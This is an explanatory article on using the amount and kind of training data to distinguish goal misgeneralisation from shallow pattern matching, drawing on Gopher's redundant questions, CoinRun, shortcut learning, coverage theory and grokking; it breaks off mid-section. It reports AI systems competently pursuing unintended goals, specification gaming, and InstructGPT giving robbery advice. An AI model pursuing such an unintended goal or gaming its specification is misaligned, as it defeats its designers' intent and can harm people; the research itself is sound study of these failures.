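# How the amount of training data is used to tell misgeneralisation from shallow pattern matching in AI models

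## Two explanations for a model's errors

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, with the aim that it will also handle inputs it hasn't seen. When it fails on new inputs, researchers usually offer one of two explanations. The first is shallow pattern matching, in which the model answers from surface features of the input, or from the input's resemblance to training examples, without using the structure that the task depends on. The second is misgeneralisation, in which the model learns a rule that fits the training data but differs from the one its designers intended, and applies that rule competently and consistently to new inputs. Both explanations can account for the same wrong answer, so researchers look for further evidence. Much of this evidence concerns how much training data the model needed, what kind it needed, and how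 its errors change when it gets more.

### Gopher's redundant questions

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a small example that people have interpreted in both ways. The researchers asked Gopher, a language model built by the AI company DeepMind, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for any unknown values. They gave it ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, then tested it on expressions with one, three or no unknowns. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still always asked the user at least one unnecessary question before answering, such as "What's 6?".

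Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because Gopher could still run the dialogue with the new expressions and only its goal was wrong. According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post from the same team, they wanted a task that requires gathering information because they guessed that a model might come to treat the gathering as valuable for its own sake. The idea worked immediately, and this successful prediction is some evidence for the rule behind it.

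However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because faulty pattern matching would produce the same transcript. One reader objected online that the failure was an ordinary case of next-word prediction leading to such pattern matching. In all ten examples, a question from the model comes before the answer, so a system that continues text by resemblance to what it has just read would also produce a question there.

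Gopher is an older model, and its mistake doesn't show how current models handle sums. But such mistakes are still hard to interpret. In 2026, researchers train models, find stable and patterned errors in them, and disagree about what the models have learned.

### What counts as misgeneralisation

The standard definition of goal misgeneralisation comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues consider an agent that moves to an environment unlike its training environment. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one its designers chose. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent does nothing sensible. Their conference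 slides illustrate capability failure with a video-game agent that can no longer play competently after a change in image contrast corrupts what it sees. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI agents, still quotes the definition.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which presents the DeepMind team's examples, extends the idea from reinforcement learning to learning algorithms generally. It defines the failure as one in which the learned program "competently pursues an undesired goal", and stresses that this can happen even when the designers' specification is correct. If the system instead exploits a flaw in the specification, the problem is called specification gaming.

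"Acts capably" and "appears to optimise" are loose phrases, and Langosco and colleagues try to tighten them. Take the path an agent follows in the new environment and calculate its probability in two ways. One calculation supposes that the path came from something pursuing a goal, and averages over many possible goals. The other supposes that it came from a mere device, a fixed mapping from situations to actions with no goal behind it, and averages over many such mappings. The agent has misgeneralised if its reward is low and, on average over its paths,

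P(path | goal-directed agent) > P(path | device).

Langosco and colleagues checked this on a small grid, using versions of a program that reliably reaches a goal in a fixed place. One version walks competently to the old location when the goal is moved. Another, which had memorised its sequence of steps, gets stuck when the starting point is moved. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for the first version and 0.0674 for the second.

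The two failures can therefore be told apart on a grid where someone can list every possible goal. The paper acknowledges that in larger environments the computation soon becomes intractable and a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. It also says that the two failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from inputs paired with correct answers. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, which is much closer to supervised learning than to navigating a maze. This is why researchers are interested in indirect evidence, such as the amount of training data.

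The distinction matters for safety as well as for theory. An incompetent agent causes accidents, but Langosco and colleagues point out that a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

### Shallow and systematic are not opposites

People arguing about cases like Gopher often confuse whether the model's rule uses surface or abstract features with whether the model follows that rule consistently. The experiments show that a model can follow a shallow rule consistently, although people tend to assume that a shallow model must be erratic.

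In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to favour either colour or shape. Excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. Colour is a very superficial feature, and the agent followed it fairly consistently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a starker medical case. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray images had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, with near-perfect accuracy. Combined with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, this gave reasonably good predictions until scans arrived from hospitals the classifier had not seen. By the definitions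 above, the classifier was a shallow pattern matcher, and it was consistent wherever its rule applied.

Conversely, a model can handle an abstract rule and still fail to apply it everywhere. Lake and Baroni trained a network on many small artificial languages so that it could learn the rules of a new one from a few examples, and the network became known as "perfectly systematic". *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines that network on its original grammar and on close variants, and reports failures. Slight changes to the mix of training languages produced plainly unsystematic models.

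An error's consistency across inputs also differs from its persistence over time. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) follows a model built on Meta's OPT design through training on 100 million words, testing it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Where the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentence, the preference typically appeared early and then stabilised. Such a persistent, patterned error could come from one wrong rule or from misleading word sequences learned early, and its persistence alone does not show which.

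In practice, researchers who call a failure misgeneralisation mostly mean that one rule accounts for the errors. The DeepMind team looked for such a rule in a case they later discarded. They suspected that a language model accustomed to summarising news might learn to state real-world facts, and so invent some when it summarised essays containing none. The model sometimes did this, but the team judged the results by eye, and according to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, their overall impression was that "it does weird stuff", so they left the case out of the paper.

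The claim also requires a known intended rule, and sometimes there isn't one. The same post discusses InstructGPT, which was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless but gave advice on robbing a grocery store. The raters who scored its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first. Its developers guessed that some raters would have scored such answers highly and others poorly. Whether the model departed from the intended rule depends on how those raters would have scored a polite refusal.

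### Why examples never settle the rule

Gopher's ten examples fit several rules, including "ask exactly two questions", "ask about every unknown", and "ask about every unknown, and always ask something". The trials with one and three unknowns ruled out the first rule. Only an expression with no unknowns could distinguish the other two, and the ten examples included no such expression.

More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because more than one rule fits any finite set of examples. Changing a fitting rule's answer for a single input outside the set produces a different rule that fits just as well. Most of these rules are absurd, but the examples don't exclude them. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, a term that Langosco and colleagues take from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues,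 2020).

The learner's inductive bias, its preference among rules that fit the training data equally well, must therefore determine which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. People typically use shape. The network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category. A convolutional network could not have learned the position rule from the same pictures, because its design makes it treat a shape the same way wherever it appears.

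Testing on similar pictures could not have exposed the problem, because all three rules score equally well on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source, here one with the shapes in new positions, and the rules can score differently on them.

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that making a dataset orders of magnitude larger does not make shortcuts disappear, because systematic biases in the source persist in the larger sample. They were writing mainly about images, and training sets have grown enormously since, but their reasoning still holds wherever the added data have the same ambiguity. A larger dataset can still help if it adds rare cases where the rules give different answers.

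In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) build an experiment around this difference, using English verb agreement. They call training examples ambiguous if two or more candidate rules explain them equally well, and disambiguating if the rules give different answers. In "Dogs on the donkey play", a learner that matches the verb to its grammatical subject produces "play", while a learner that matches it to the nearest noun produces "plays". Both rules usually give the correct verb because the subject is right next to the verb in most sentences.

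Variety in the training data also affects which failure appears. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise agents tend to memorise sequences of actions. There must also be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. On this account, an agent trained on varied data can become capable but learn the wrong goal if the variation never separates the proxy from the intended goal.

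### An invented example with 10,000 sentences

A made-up example shows what the two explanations predict. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 sentences like "The boats near the islands are white" and "The boat near the island is white". The two nouns always agree in number, so every sentence fits both the intended rule, that the verb agrees with the subject, and the nearest-noun rule, that it agrees with the closest noun. The model scores 99% on new sentences of this kind. Its designers then test it on 1,000 mismatched sentences, such as "The boats near the island …", and it mostly chooses "is".

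The model may have learned the nearest-noun rule, in which case it should fail on nearly all the mismatched sentences, whatever nouns they contain. Or it may be matching fragments. In that case, it writes "is" after "island" because its training data often contains "island is" and never "island are". With rarer nouns, it follows the most similar training sentence, so its answers are inconsistent. The designers now add data in two separate trials.

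| | After 10,000 more ambiguous sentences | After 10 disambiguating sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows the nearest-noun rule | It still fails on nearly all mismatched sentences | It may switch rules, and then improves even on nouns absent from the ten |
| The model matches familiar fragments | Its answers shift from sentence to sentence, depending on which fragments the new data contain | It improves on sentences that share fragments with the ten, and little elsewhere |

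A short probability calculation explains the top row. Suppose an ideal learner's inductive bias gives it starting odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the nearest-noun rule over the subject rule. Suppose also that, if either rule is true, the verb it predicts appears 99 times in 100. An ambiguous sentence is equally probable under both rules, so the odds are still 50 to 1 after 20,000 of them. A disambiguating sentence is 99 times as likely under the subject rule. One such sentence brings the odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of the subject rule, and a second brings them to about 196 to 1.

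The same arithmetic shows how the test can mislead. Ten disambiguating sentences multiply the odds by about 9 × 10¹⁹, which would not overturn a starting bias of 10³⁰ to 1. A model whose errors don't change after those sentences may therefore be a fragment matcher, or it may have a very strong starting bias towards a wrong rule. A fragment matcher can also be mistaken for a model that has learned a rule. Given enough ambiguous sentences, it will have seen nearly every noun beside its usual verb, and its errors will start to look like those of the nearest-noun rule.

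Real networks are also not ideal learners. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained small language models first on one body of text and then on English text stripped of disambiguating sentences. They tested the models on pairs of sentences where guessing scores 50%. When both stages were in English and neither contained disambiguating sentences, the models scored 56.0%. When half of the first-stage sentences were disambiguating, they scored 61.5%. When the first stage was in German, the same change raised the score from 52.8% to 54.5%. The disambiguating sentences had an effect, but it was far smaller than the complete switch expected of an ideal learner. The second stage of ambiguous training may have reduced it.

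### Three inferences from amounts of data

Learning from few examples can be a sign of misgeneralisation as easily as of success. The most familiar inference from the total amount of training data is that a model that needs an enormous number of examples must be storing them, whereas one that needs few must have found a rule. This inference relies on sample efficiency, which is how few training examples a learner needs to reach a given score on data like its training data. On such data, an unintended rule gets the same score as the intended one. A model may even learn the unintended rule sooner, since Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the goals they stand in for.

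The total is also hard to count. Developers of language models begin with pretraining, which is training on a large general corpus, and often continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set for a particular task or behaviour. Gopher's ten examples came after training, in the prompt, and changed none of its internal numbers. Gopher looks like a quick learner if it learned to ask questions from those ten examples alone, but a slow one if it also learned from the many dialogues in the text it had already processed.

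Researchers can also draw an inference from what happens when they add data, as in the table. This takes more preparation, because they need candidate rules in advance, examples that separate those rules, and test inputs that share no fragments with those examples. But the results can give some evidence about which rule the model follows. Langosco and colleagues added data of this kind in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

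The remaining inference is that if two learners receive the same data but learn different rules, their inductive biases must differ, as with the simple network and the convolutional one. Researchers would like to make the same comparison between models and people, and linguists have long argued that children could not learn the rules of grammar from the finite speech they hear without strong biases of their own. But the inference requires the data to be the same, or at least comparable. A person who sorts the stars and moons by shape has spent years looking at objects from every angle and in every position, while the network was trained only on the pictures.

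## A formal account of pattern matching and the data it needs

Researchers can test the claim that a model only matches fragments if they can work out in advance which new inputs such matching could get right. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, do this for a small family of artificial tasks. They define the inputs that a learner could get right by swapping interchangeable fragments, prove how much data it needs to get right all the ones it should, and compare the result with networks trained from scratch.

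### Interchangeable fragments

Every input in these tasks is a sequence of tokens (word-like units) of the same fixed length, and every answer is a single token. Write f for the function that gives the correct answer, and D for the set of training inputs. Pick some of the positions in a sequence, and let a and a′ be two fragments that could fill them. Whatever fills the other positions is the context. The fragments a and a′ are functionally k-equivalent in D if

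- D contains both a and a′ in at least k shared contexts, and
- f(a, c) = f(a′, c) for every shared context c.

The number k is the amount of evidence the learner needs before it treats two fragments as interchangeable. At k = 1, a single shared context is enough.

The substitution graph contains every possible input and links two of them whenever swapping one k-equivalent fragment for another turns one input into the other. The k-coverage of D consists of the training inputs plus every input connected to one of them by a path in this graph. It depends on D and k, but not on the neural network.

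Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by these swaps. An earlier version of the work, *The Coverage Principle* (2025), presents the limit as a principle: a learner that relies on pattern matching can generalise reliably only within coverage. This follows directly from the 2026 definition. Experiments can instead test how closely real networks resemble such a learner.

### Six questions about Clara

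An invented example is small enough to check by hand. Each question names a person, a relation and something to look up, so "Ben, aunt, job" asks what Ben's aunt does for a living. Answering takes two steps, or hops:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

Anna's mother, Ben's aunt and Dev's boss are all the same woman, Clara, whose name never appears in the data. Here f₁ maps each of these descriptions to Clara, and f₂ looks up the fact about her.

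| Training question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anna, mother, city | Leeds |
| Anna, mother, job | nurse |
| Anna, mother, pet | parrot |
| Ben, aunt, city | Leeds |
| Ben, aunt, job | nurse |
| Dev, boss, car | Volvo |

The question "Ben, aunt, pet" is not in the training data. The fragments "Ben, aunt" and "Anna, mother" both appear with "city" and with "job", and their answers agree each time, so they are 2-equivalent. Replacing "Ben, aunt" with "Anna, mother" gives "Anna, mother, pet", which is a training question. The unseen question is therefore inside the 2-coverage, and the learner answers "parrot". It is outside the 3-coverage because the fragments share only two contexts.

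"Dev, boss, pet" has the same correct answer and is equally in-distribution, since the data include one question about Dev's boss and another about Clara's pet. But "Dev, boss" appears only with "car", and no other fragment appears with "car". Choosing different positions doesn't help, because wherever these questions share some other context, their answers differ, so the question is outside coverage even at k = 1. A person with only this table couldn't answer it either, since nothing in the table links Dev's boss to Anna's mother. Adding the training question "Dev, boss, city", with the answer "Leeds", would bring it inside the 1-coverage.

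### Accuracy and the number of shared contexts

Chang and colleagues' main experiment has the same two-hop form, but uses 50 tokens and random lookup tables in place of family and work relations. Each table has 2,500 entries, of which the researchers allowed 70% to be used in training. This left about 61,000 possible inputs, and they drew 10,000 of them at random. They trained a 96-million-parameter network with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, from scratch for 50,000 passes over these examples. They tested it on 2,000 new inputs whose table entries had all appeared in training, and on 2,000 inputs that needed at least one entry that had not.

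Accuracy rose strongly with the largest k at which a test input was still covered. Inputs supported by many shared contexts were answered correctly early in training, while those with few lagged even after very long training. For inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50, however long training ran.

Any learner would have to guess on inputs outside coverage, because the table entries are random and the training data gives no information about an entry that training never used. GPT-2's result on these inputs is therefore weaker evidence about the model than it might seem. Chang and colleagues treat these inputs as a control group.

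With 5,000 examples, every in-distribution test input was already covered, meaning that it had at least one shared context to support it. A learner that needed only one shared context (k = 1) would therefore score 100%. The real network needed about 20,000 examples to generalise fully within 100 passes of fitting its training data, so coverage alone was not enough. The network tended to get inputs with more support right first. Some of this effect may come from familiarity, because fragments that appear often in training also tend to share more contexts with others.

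The researchers also found that, for inputs with good support, the network's internal representations were similar for pairs (x₁, x₂) that lead to the same intermediate state (Clara in the invented example). They measured this as the average similarity between pairs with the same state minus the average between pairs with different states. The difference was 0.28 for inputs with a k below 3, 0.50 for those with a k above 3, and zero for those outside coverage. When they replaced one of these representations with another input's, the answer changed accordingly, so the network was using them.

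### How much data full coverage takes

Suppose there are n tokens and N training examples drawn at random. Chang and colleagues prove that a learner which generalises throughout the k-coverage will, with high probability, get every in-distribution input right once N reaches roughly

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k increases. At k = 2, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold.

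The reason lies in how the substitution graph connects pairs (x₁, x₂) that lead to the same intermediate state, like the different ways of referring to Clara. There are n² pairs and about n states, so each state has about n pairs. The graph links two of a state's pairs if they share at least k observed third tokens. If these links connect all the pairs for a state, an answer observed for any of them carries over to all the others, and every in-distribution input that goes through that state is covered.

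There are n³ possible inputs, so a particular one is in the training set with probability of about p = N/n³. Two pairs both appear with a given third token with probability p², and since there are n third tokens, they share about np² contexts on average. When that number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k. A pair has about n possible partners and needs at least one of them, so the threshold is where

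n × (np²)^k ≈ 1.

This gives p ≈ n^(−0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n³ gives the exponent in the theorem. The shortcut omits logarithms and constants, and it treats having a partner as equivalent to being connected to everything. The full proof justifies that simplification with known results on random graphs, which show that for k ≥ 2, isolated points are the last obstacle to a connected graph.

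The theorem also gives a lower bound on the data needed, though a less general one. For k of 2 or more, there are two-hop tasks on which such a learner will probably fail with less data than this. The proof assumes that two different intermediate states never give the same answers on k or more third tokens. In random tables of 50 tokens, a few pairs of states will typically agree on five or six third tokens, so this part of the theorem doesn't strictly cover a learner that needs only two or three shared contexts.

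### The measured exponents

To measure the exponent, Chang and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200 and looked for the smallest training set that was sufficient for each number. A training set was sufficient if the network reached 99% test accuracy within 100 passes of reaching 99% on its training data. They repeated this for two harder tasks. In the parallel two-hop task, two separate lookups feed a third, and in the three-hop task, three lookups follow one another. They also tried Mamba, a different network design, on the two-hop task with up to 100 tokens.

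| Network | Two-hop | Parallel two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 68 million parameters | 2.13 | 2.47 | 2.61 |
| GPT-2, 96 million | 2.26 | 2.35 (also given as 2.43) | 2.50 (also given as 2.58) |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 2.28 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| Mamba | 2.00 | not reported | not reported |

The two-hop figures all fall in the predicted range, and the amount of data needed grows no more slowly for a network with about 20 times as many parameters. The paper concludes that the scaling comes mainly from the data rather than the network's capacity or design.

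This test is fairly easy to pass, though. Any learner that sees only final answers needs on the order of n² examples, because the two random tables hold about 2n² independent entries and each example reveals one token. The predicted range of 2 to 2.5 therefore starts at the minimum for any method. The measurements are also coarse, because the researchers checked only that 75% of each reported training-set size was too little. An error of that size could move an exponent by about 0.2 over this range of tokens. The exponent also depends on how success is defined. When the researchers instead required 95% test accuracy within 10 passes of reaching 95% on the training data, the 96-million-parameter network's two-hop exponent fell from 2.26 to 2.06.

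The theorem doesn't cover the deeper tasks, but their higher exponents are consistent with other evidence. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops, and found that the data required grew exponentially with the number of hops. Training on easier questions first reduced this requirement but did not remove it.

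### When one token matters twice

Swapping fragments works badly when a token affects the answer by more than one route. Suppose the questions about Clara ask what birthday present to buy her. The answer depends on both who she is and the relation, since people buy different things for a mother and a boss. "Anna, mother" and "Ben, aunt" still lead to Clara, but they are no longer interchangeable. Only another person whose mother is Clara could replace Anna.

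Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version of the task, x₂ feeds into both f₁ and f₂. With 50 tokens, a pair in the ordinary two-hop task has about 50 others that lead to the same state. If the second token must also match, that number falls to about one.

GPT-2 failed to generalise fully on this task even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way. After 36,000 passes, one network reached 96% accuracy, but it represented the intermediate state differently for each value of x₂.

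Chang and colleagues see this as a failure to find the true intermediate state, but a random task gives little reason to expect the network to find it. If f₂ is random, its output for Clara as a mother gives no information about its output for Clara as a boss, so a single representation of Clara would not help to predict any answer. In real tasks the two outputs would usually have something in common, and missing this would hurt a learner's predictions more.

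### Training on the intermediate step

Chain-of-thought training teaches a model to write its intermediate steps before the answer. In the invented example, the training answer to "Dev, boss, car" would become "Clara, Volvo", which shows the model that Clara is Dev's boss. If the other answers also name Clara, "Dev, boss, pet" becomes two familiar lookups.

This substantially reduced the data that Chang and colleagues' networks needed. The three-hop exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the two-hop exponent from 2.26 to 2.09. The five-hop exponent was only 1.80, so extra hops no longer made the growth steeper. Accuracy on the task with path ambiguity improved but stayed short of perfect under conditions that were sufficient for the ordinary two-hop task, and the internal representations still depended partly on x₂.

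The number of training examples alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned. Two training sets with the same questions and final answers can support very different generalisation if one also shows the intermediate steps.

### Generalising beyond coverage

Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalise, both of which can work on inputs outside coverage. One uses a property of a function that holds for all its inputs. A learner that treats addition as commutative can answer 5 + 3 after seeing 3 + 5, and a learner that treats some part of the input as irrelevant can ignore it everywhere. The other reuses an operation. If both hops use the same lookup, a learner can apply what it learned about the lookup in one hop to the other. The main experiments use random tables, which rule out both ways of generalising.

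Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied a task where reuse is possible. They built an artificial database of 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities, and trained networks on all the facts along with 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of all the two-hop training questions, then tested the networks on two-hop questions built only from those facts. Strictly, coverage isn't defined here, because single facts and two-hop questions have different lengths, but no swap among the two-hop training questions could reach the test questions.

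An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, failed completely no matter how long it trained. A transformer that passed its input through the same layers repeatedly succeeded. According to the researchers, the ordinary transformer could find the intermediate entity in its early layers, but had not stored the held-out facts in the later layers, where it needed them for the second hop. Reusing the layers gives both hops access to the same stored facts.

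So the training data do not always determine how far a network generalises. GPT-2 and Mamba behaved alike on tasks that could be solved only by swapping fragments, whereas here the design determined the outcome. Even with the ordinary design, according to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), GPT-2-like models do carry composition over to held-out facts when the training data lead them to represent those facts and the practised ones in a common form. Writing out the steps also helps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which this raised accuracy on questions of this kind to nearly 100%.

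### Which errors more data should remove

If a model is matching patterns in Chang and colleagues' sense, more data of the same kind should remove its errors on inputs that are covered but have little support. The model should get the best-supported inputs right first and rare combinations last. More data should also remove errors on questions like "Dev, boss, pet", because further sampling will eventually supply the missing link. It can't help with a step that the source of the data never includes. Path ambiguity is an awkward case because extra data helps, but the learner may need almost every possible input.

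More data of the same kind can also correct some errors that look like misgeneralisation. Suppose we add a seventh question to the six, "Finn, neighbour, city", whose answer is also "Leeds". Finn's neighbour is not Clara, but at k = 1 this one shared answer makes "Finn, neighbour" interchangeable with "Anna, mother", and the learner will confidently answer that Finn's neighbour has a parrot. If an eighth question shows that the neighbour is a teacher, the two pairs are no longer interchangeable.

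By contrast, adding ambiguous data, such as the earlier sentences with two matching nouns, never brings a sentence with mismatched nouns into coverage. In "The boats near the islands are white", swapping can replace "boats" with "ships", because both appear before "near the islands" and both take "are". It can never replace "boats" with "boat", because the two never share a context. The same goes for "islands" and "island". Every swap therefore leaves the two nouns matching in number, so "The boats near the island" stays outside coverage.

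If a model still answers "is" on nearly all such sentences, these swaps can't explain its behaviour. The nearest-noun rule relies on an assumed property of the function, that the first noun is irrelevant. The data equally support the subject rule, which treats the second noun as irrelevant. On this account, this kind of misgeneralisation happens when a learner goes beyond its coverage by assuming the wrong property. Consistent errors outside coverage are therefore evidence for it, provided that they also occur with rarer nouns, where familiar fragments such as "island is" can't explain them.

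### Limits of the account

It's unclear how much of this applies to tasks with real structure. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may explain some known weaknesses of language models, such as the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Coverage predicts that failure, but the researchers applied it to a failure that was already known and did not measure the coverage of any natural dataset.

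Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, use more realistic tasks, made of chains of operations on text such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. They tested small GPT-2-style models on new chains of familiar operations. Models trained only on final outputs seemed to generalise, but mostly when a new chain had the same overall effect as one in training. When the researchers removed these overlaps, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The equivalence here is between whole procedures instead of parts of an input, so the result doesn't directly confirm Chang and colleagues' theory, but it shows that a similar substitution can look like composition when the functions aren't random.

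The restriction to inputs of fixed length is a more practical obstacle. The method for calculating coverage checks every way of dividing the positions into fragment and context. A three-token input has six such divisions, but a 20-token input has more than a million. The method also needs the complete training set. Nobody could run it in this form on a large language model's training text, which is one reason researchers test finished models with altered problems instead.

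The definition also makes pattern matching quite powerful. A learner may swap fragments of any size and chain together any number of swaps, and with enough data it gets every in-distribution two-hop question right. The networks that did this had formed an internal representation of the hidden intermediate state and used it to answer. This is hard to call shallow pattern matching, which by definition ignores the structure the task depends on. A model could stay within its coverage and still have learned the intended rule, at least for every input where the data determine the rule.

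## Small models trained from scratch

Coverage identifies the inputs an idealised learner could get right by swapping fragments. To find out what determines the rule a real network learns, researchers train small networks from scratch, so that they know every training example. They then change one property of the training set at a time, such as the number of examples, their variety, or the mix of kinds. The earliest experiments below date from 2023, and their networks were tiny even then. These experiments provide evidence about how training data can determine which rule a network learns, but little about the abilities of current models.

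### Why memorising gets more expensive

The effect of the number of training examples is clearest in arithmetic. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where totals start again from zero at 113. They trained it on a random subset of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

On tasks like this, a network often fits all its training sums quickly but fails on new ones. After much more training on the same sums, it starts to get the new ones right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. It's unclear why further training should change anything when the network already answers every training example correctly.

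Varma and colleagues explain it by cost. They suppose that the network contains two mechanisms, or circuits, which both answer the training sums correctly. One circuit has memorised them. The other computes the answer by a general method, which earlier research had worked out: it turns each number into a rotation and adds the angles. Training also includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters (the network's internal numbers), so it minimises

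prediction error + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once every answer is right, training can still reduce the prediction error by making the network more confident. That takes larger parameters, which the penalty discourages. Training therefore shifts towards whichever circuit reaches a given confidence with smaller parameters.

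P is the parameter size a circuit needs to reach a standard level of confidence on the training set. Adding one more sum to the set leaves P unchanged if the circuit already answers it correctly. If the circuit gets it wrong, training must alter the parameters to fit it, and P tends to rise. The general circuit gets every new sum right, so its P doesn't depend on D, the number of training examples, but the memorising circuit must store nearly every new sum, so its P grows with D.

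For a very small training set, of fewer than five sums or so, Varma and colleagues assume that memorising is cheaper. If that is right, and if there are enough possible sums for the cost of memorising to keep growing, the two costs must be equal at some critical dataset size:

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen.

A simplified model shows how training would divide the work on either side of this point. Suppose both circuits give the same scores on the training set, and their outputs have weights w_gen and w_mem. The prediction error depends only on the total weight, so training settles on the split with the smallest penalty. Suppose also that giving a circuit weight w multiplies its parameter size by w^(1/κ), where κ is a constant that depends on the network. If κ is below 2, the cheapest split is

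w_gen / w_mem = (P_mem / P_gen)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

When κ = 1.2, the exponent is 3, so if memorising needs parameters twice as large, the general circuit gets eight times as much weight as the memorising one. If κ is 2 or more, the circuit that needs smaller parameters gets all the weight. Neither result depends on α, the strength of the weight decay, so the critical size shouldn't either.

### Either side of the critical size

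Varma and colleagues first measured how large a network's parameters had to be to reach a given confidence, either by memorising or by using the general method. To isolate memorising, they trained networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. These networks needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew, while the size needed by networks that had learned the general method stayed the same. The required size varied a good deal with the random starting point, and some memorising circuits needed smaller parameters than some general ones.

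The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned if it continues training on too few of the same examples. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on a small part of that set. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They call this ungrokking and also found it on other arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

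Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended training with middling accuracy on new sums, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed there for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. These results favour the version of the model in which training mixes the circuits over the version in which one circuit takes all the weight.

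However, the critical size depends on what the network has already learned. A network that started from random parameters needed about 2,000 examples to reach roughly 70% on new sums, while networks that had already learned the general method kept about 70% with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

The theory also has gaps. Grokking happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and the researchers can only guess at what takes its place. They also assume that there are no solutions between pure memorising and the general method, but a language task probably has many partial solutions.

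Even where the theory holds, it only explains why more data would favour a rule over a list of memorised answers, not why that rule would be the intended one. The nearest-noun rule from the earlier example also gets every new ambiguous sentence right, so by the same reasoning, adding more of these sentences wouldn't make a model less likely to learn it.

### More examples or more tasks

A larger dataset usually contains more variety too, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated them. Their networks do in-context learning, which means that they work out a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs, each with a random list x and a target

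y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The network has to predict the target for each new x.

The researchers drew M tasks at random from a bell-shaped distribution and trained the network only on those. But every training prompt had fresh values of x and fresh noise, so they could generate as much data as they liked about the same M tasks. They wanted the network to handle any task from the distribution, including those it had never trained on.

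There are two natural ways to estimate w from a prompt. The best method for the M training tasks compares the prompt with each of them and takes a weighted average:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_M w_M, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25, and the sum runs over the pairs in the prompt. A training task that fits those pairs well gets a large weight. The best method for the full distribution is ridge regression, which makes no reference to the training tasks:

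ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the lists x from the prompt, y contains their targets, and I is the identity matrix.

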